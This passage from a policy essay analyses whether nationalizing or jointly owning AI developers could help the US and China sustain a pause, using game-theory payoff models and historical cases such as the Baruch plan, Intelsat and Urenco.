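Formal ownership might change very little if each government already treats the other's developers as arms of the state. This objection is largely right about enforcement. A Chinese leader who believes Washington can make OpenAI and Anthropic do whatever it wants will not be reassured when Washington buys them. Nor would an American president be reassured if Beijing bought DeepSeek, whose owners could hardly defy a direct order from the Party.

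Ownership could still change whether the rival believes Washington is willing to comply. Before a takeover, Beijing might think Washington influenced its developers but cared mainly about economic growth. Afterward, it might think Washington wanted a weapon. In the invented example, a rival that already put American enforcement at 0.95 and willingness at 0.8 would put the probability of compliance at 0.76. If nationalization raised its estimate of enforcement to 0.98 but lowered its estimate of willingness to 0.70, that probability would fall to 0.69. The change in the rival's estimate of willingness would depend partly on the form of the takeover. A state-owned company with civilian managers and published accounts would look less threatening than a classified project under the Pentagon.

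The same suspicion also gives a government a reason to want firm control. If Beijing assumes that American companies act on Washington's orders, it will treat any large violation as deliberate, even one by a company that deceived its own government. Washington would then be blamed for its developers' conduct without an owner's power to prevent it. In September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. The AI channel could help them explain such a violation. But an explanation is easier to believe if the government can show that it has already stopped the offender, and a clear law with inspections could give it that power just as well as ownership could.

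### Whether the race is a trust dilemma at all

All of this assumes that each government prefers a joint pause to racing ahead while its rival pauses. Many people think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would rather race ahead while its rival pauses. If racing alone scored 5 in the earlier example and a joint pause still scored 4, a government would do better by racing, even if it fully trusted its rival to pause.

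Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how either situation could arise in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first country to reach artificial general intelligence receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Before subtracting c, accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c. If c is larger, joint restraint can be stable, but each country will still accelerate when it expects the other to.

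The payoffs determine how much trust a government needs. It does better by showing restraint if the probability that its rival complies is greater than the advantage divided by the shared cost, c. Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, so the advantage is 1.2. If c is 1, no amount of trust is enough. If c is 1.8, the government needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival, as in the first example, and if c is 12, a 10 percent chance is enough. Ownership could raise A by giving the government a larger share of the winner's profits, which would increase the trust required. The model compares two speeds of development and does not include a complete halt, but the same reasoning applies to one.

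Katzke and Futerman are relatively optimistic. They think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that joint restraint is far better than any alternative. Their illustrative scores for the possible outcomes (10, 2, 1 and 0) imply that a government needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will comply, so they expect imperfect verification to be enough.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. But if losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, a government in the nine-times case that faces an 11 percent chance of catastrophe would still need to be about 90 percent confident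 that its rival would pause too. At a 20 percent chance, 44 percent confidence is enough. Calling the race a trust dilemma therefore doesn't settle whether a pause is realistic.

The countries may also have unequal reasons to comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They measure the harm of losing control against the value of winning safely. For two equal and hostile rivals who are fairly sure of what superintelligence requires, their formulas give three ranges:

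- If the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of winning, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so trust decides.
- Above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

In this model, a country with enough of a lead to win 73 percent of the time when both sides take the same precautions will keep to a joint pause if the harm is at least 0.4 times the value of winning. The country behind will do so only if the harm is at least 2.8 times that value, because cutting corners gives it a chance to catch up. The United States is ahead by some months, so in the model China would need more persuading. State ownership of American developers would do little to change that unless China saw it as proof that the US government could really stop development.

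Root (2026) is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make cooperation harder still. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Shared dangers also decide the result in the other models.

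Those dangers influence leaders only if they believe in them. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 as signs that concern is rising. Trump's and Guo's remarks in September suggest that neither government was yet concerned enough to slow down. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is what a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to say. But Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd if it thinks second place would be a disaster. Public statements also serve as bargaining positions, so they are weak evidence of what either leader would accept in private.

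Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other's cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that this works less well for AI if the decisive breakthrough could come soon, since the winner may never face the punishment. Restraint would then depend on catching violations early and responding at once. A government that preferred to cheat would not use its power to halt a developer it owned, and could instead order that developer to train in secret.

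## Would ownership shared between rival states work better?

A government can most easily order a developer to cheat on a pause if no other country has a say in how the developer is run. Rival governments might therefore trust each other more if they jointly owned the developers. American officials considered a similar idea for nuclear energy in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

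### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous plants

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. They included David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, they concluded that inspections would fail if governments kept their own atomic plants.

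Uranium goes through mostly the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. Guarding a single enrichment plant might take 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary police work, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat as well.

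The consultants wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and some power stations, using fuel unsuitable for weapons. Inspectors would no longer have to ask why a country had opened a uranium mine, because any mine that did not belong to the authority would be illegal and its existence would be a "red light".

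For AI, an international body could own every data center large enough for a frontier training run. Any national data center that large would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to distinguish training from ordinary use. But the international body would have to take over much of the work that large data centers already do for banks, hospitals and more than a billion users of AI. Uranium, by contrast, had few commercial uses in 1946, so hardly anyone would have lost a business by giving it up.

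The Atomic Development Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. It could not have defended them by force, but if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs. The consultants thought the first government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. A government that seized a large data center could finish a frontier training run in about a month, so spreading data centers in the same way would give other countries much less time to respond than spreading the plants would have.

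The consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nationally owned reactors and enrichment plants in dozens of countries since the 1970s, and few governments have made weapons with material from the sites it was inspecting. North Korea did so after expelling the inspectors in 2002, using plutonium from fuel they had kept under seal. International ownership might not have prevented that, because the fuel would still have been in North Korea.

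### What Baruch changed and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, describes how Baruch and his advisers altered it. Mining executives had told him that an international body would upset wages and be hard to manage. His plan therefore gave the authority "dominion" over uranium deposits, a vaguer term that allowed national companies to keep mining under license. Baruch also wanted to punish countries that broke the agreement, without letting them veto the punishment in the Security Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed such penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable.

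Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first agree to ban atomic bombs and, within three months, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

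The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also rejected international ownership itself, calling it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He said it would let foreigners interfere in a country's internal affairs. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union expected to lose votes in the new authority and wanted to keep its veto.

Baruch might have done better to compromise on the veto, but that probably would not have been enough to produce an agreement. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb and tested it in August 1949. The talks ended that November.

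China might raise similar objections to joint ownership of AI developers if it had to open its data centers while the United States kept its best models and a majority of the votes. A simple pause would avoid only part of this problem. Both countries would stop on the same day and keep their laboratories, but the country that was ahead would remain ahead.

### Private developers with foreign shareholders

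Rival states could share ownership without creating a new international body. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a private alternative, in which a company and its host government can each stop a project. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could buy shares alongside private investors, with each government perhaps limited to 20 percent of a company. Some shares might carry extra votes, which the company could reserve for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.

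The host government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise harder to break, the company could put data centers and copies of its models in several countries. Influential people at home and abroad would also own shares and would resist any attempt to take them.

Bostrom expects rivals to race less under shared ownership than against a national project. An American state project would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere, and China would gain little from its success. If China's government and its richest citizens owned shares in American developers, they would profit from those developers' success and could vote on what the developers built. He does not think this would currently persuade a rival to give up its own AI projects, because the United States might still refuse to sell it the most capable systems.

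The United States might also refuse to sell the shares. It already screens foreign investments in sensitive companies and can block them or limit the investor's votes. In June 2026 it would not let foreigners use two of Anthropic's models, so it seems very unlikely to give China a vote on how Anthropic trains its next model.

China would have reason to doubt the promise as well. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution, France and Iran argued for more than a decade about the loan and Iran's claim to some of the uranium. Iran eventually got its money back but never received any uranium, and its officials have often cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

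### Whether foreign shareholders would accept a halt

The invented numbers in the earlier model of the AI race illustrate how cross-ownership might help. The winner received 10 and the loser 4. A country that neglected safety while its rival was careful gained 1.2, more than the 1 it lost from the added danger.

Suppose each country now owns 20 percent of the other's developers. The winner keeps 80 percent of its 10 and receives 20 percent of the loser's 4, for a total of 8.8, while the loser gets 5.2. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3.6, and the gain from neglecting safety falls to 0.72. That is less than the cost of 1, so each country does better by being careful if it is at least 72 percent sure the other will be too.

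However, shares can't transfer military power. If half of the original gap of 6 came from a military advantage, cross-ownership would reduce the gap only to 4.8, and each country would have to be 96 percent sure that the other would pause. So cross-ownership could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but the countries might still need more trust than they have.

A complete halt, however, would cost owners in both countries money. Cross-ownership reduces what a country gains by beating its rival, but not what the two can gain together by continuing. If China owned 20 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a pause halved the companies' June 2026 value, China would lose about $175 billion. That is around 1 percent of its annual output, which Beijing could afford if it feared AI enough. A small state that had invested much of its wealth in AI might find its loss harder to accept.

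The influential shareholders who were supposed to protect a company from seizure would also have reason to oppose a pause. They would be spread across many countries, so several governments negotiating the pause might hear the same objections from their own wealthy citizens and pension funds.

Treaty promises to foreign investors could also make a halt more expensive. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall took the country to international arbitration. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. It still closed the power stations. Bostrom would let the host government halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, but a treaty protecting investors would need to say clearly that investors could not claim compensation for a pause.

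Foreign owners would get some information from a listed developer's accounts, which would show any heavy spending on chips during a pause. But a government that limited foreign investors' voting rights would probably limit their access to secrets too. China would then have a passive minority stake, which is the kind of ownership least helpful to a pause.

Bostrom also suggests a mechanism that might do more for a pause than the shares would. Nine countries, for example, could each hold a secret digital key and regularly send a signed message to a company's data centers, which would keep running only if at least four messages arrived. Any six countries could then shut the data centers down by withholding their messages, but five could not. Bostrom intends this to stop the host government from seizing the company, but six countries could also use it to impose a pause. But the host controls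 the buildings and might be able to replace the hardware that checks the messages.

### An AI project modeled on Intelsat

Governments could instead own the AI project themselves. Intelsat, an international organization set up in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites, is a popular model. Its members paid for the satellites and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes. In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested it as a model for developing AGI.

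Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a project that the United States would found with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries.

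The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need other countries holding about 15 percent of the votes to pass one. The examples of major decisions don't include starting or stopping a training run, so the United States could apparently order or refuse a pause without its partners' consent. But the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers, in case the United States tried to take them over.

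The project would make a short pause easier if it had no competitors close behind, because its members could then stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing their lead. But to get that lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over its development. People who want a pause because they think AI is already moving too fast would probably not accept that trade.

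Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not agree to that. It also prefers a coalition of democracies, which it thinks would be less likely to turn into a dictatorship. It acknowledges that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict. To make it easier for China to join later, it would leave Taiwan out of the founding group.

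China would gain little power by doing so. Countries that stopped frontier training would share 10 percent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent, just short of the 1 percent needed for a board seat. If it also bought all 23 percent of the equity on sale to new members, it would have about 24 percent of the votes, still too few to block a major decision alone. The Soviet Union objected to much the same imbalance in 1946.

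Intelsat did not unite the superpowers. The Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Even some American allies disliked the arrangement. When France and West Germany needed American rockets for their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. France then pushed for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A ban on frontier training outside a mostly American AI project might similarly encourage countries to reduce their dependence on American chips.

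### Urenco, a uranium company with three owners

Urenco shows that governments can share ownership of a dangerous technology for decades. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company under a treaty they signed in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970. Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. The same centrifuges can make uranium for power stations, which need a slightly larger share of the lighter atoms than natural uranium contains, or for bombs, which need a much larger share.

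The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the other third. The Treaty of Almelo forbids the partners to use the company's uranium for nuclear weapons. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on important questions, such as sharing the technology with another country. Each government therefore has a veto regardless of how much it has invested, whereas the American majority in the plan modeled on Intelsat depends on investment.

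International inspectors also visit the enrichment plants, although the plants' owners want to keep the centrifuge designs secret. In the early 1980s the governments with centrifuge plants agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls several times a year at about two hours' notice. Inspectors check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make material for bombs, but they do not need to see inside the centrifuges. AI inspectors might likewise be able to check how a data center's chips are connected without seeing the model running on them.

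Urenco's owners have sometimes disagreed about how cautious to be. In 1978 the Dutch parliament delayed a plan to supply enriched uranium to Brazil because it wanted stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. West Germany was selling Brazil the reactors and wanted the deal to go ahead, and the Dutch eventually compromised. The veto gave the most cautious owner some influence, but its partners had enough money at stake that they pressed it to give way.

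Joint ownership may also make it harder for one government to close a plant. Germany shut down its last nuclear power stations in April 2023 but still lets Urenco enrich uranium at Gronau. Its treaty with Britain and the Netherlands is probably one reason, although jobs and exports matter too. If several governments owned an AI project, a government that wanted to stop training at home might face similar pressure from the others.

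Urenco's greatest failure was a leak of centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later ran the Pakistani smuggling network, started work in 1972 for a Dutch company that helped develop the centrifuges. In 1974 he spent sixteen days at the Almelo plant translating secret German designs, reportedly without the proper security clearance. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and a list of suppliers, which Pakistan used to enrich uranium for the bombs it tested in 1998.

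Khan worked for a contractor in one partner country and copied designs from another. A jointly owned AI project would have the same weakness, because any partner's staff or contractors could leak its secrets. A theft could also do more damage, because a stolen model can run as soon as the thief has enough chips, whereas Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from the drawings. Forethought proposes encrypting the models and giving each founding country only part of the data needed to use them.

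Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were also NATO allies under American protection when they founded Urenco. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make any. The three countries had little reason to fear that a partner would use its plant to attack them. The United States and China have no such trust, so Urenco is better evidence for a joint project among American allies than for one between rivals.

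Argentina and Brazil are closer to the Chinese-American case. Both had military governments that secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. They began visiting each other's nuclear sites in the late 1980s, and in 1991 they created an agency through which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Both had returned to civilian rule by then and neither had a bomb, which made agreement much easier than it would be between the United States and China. But they restrained their rivalry without sharing ownership of their plants, an approach the 1946 report had rejected as hopeless.
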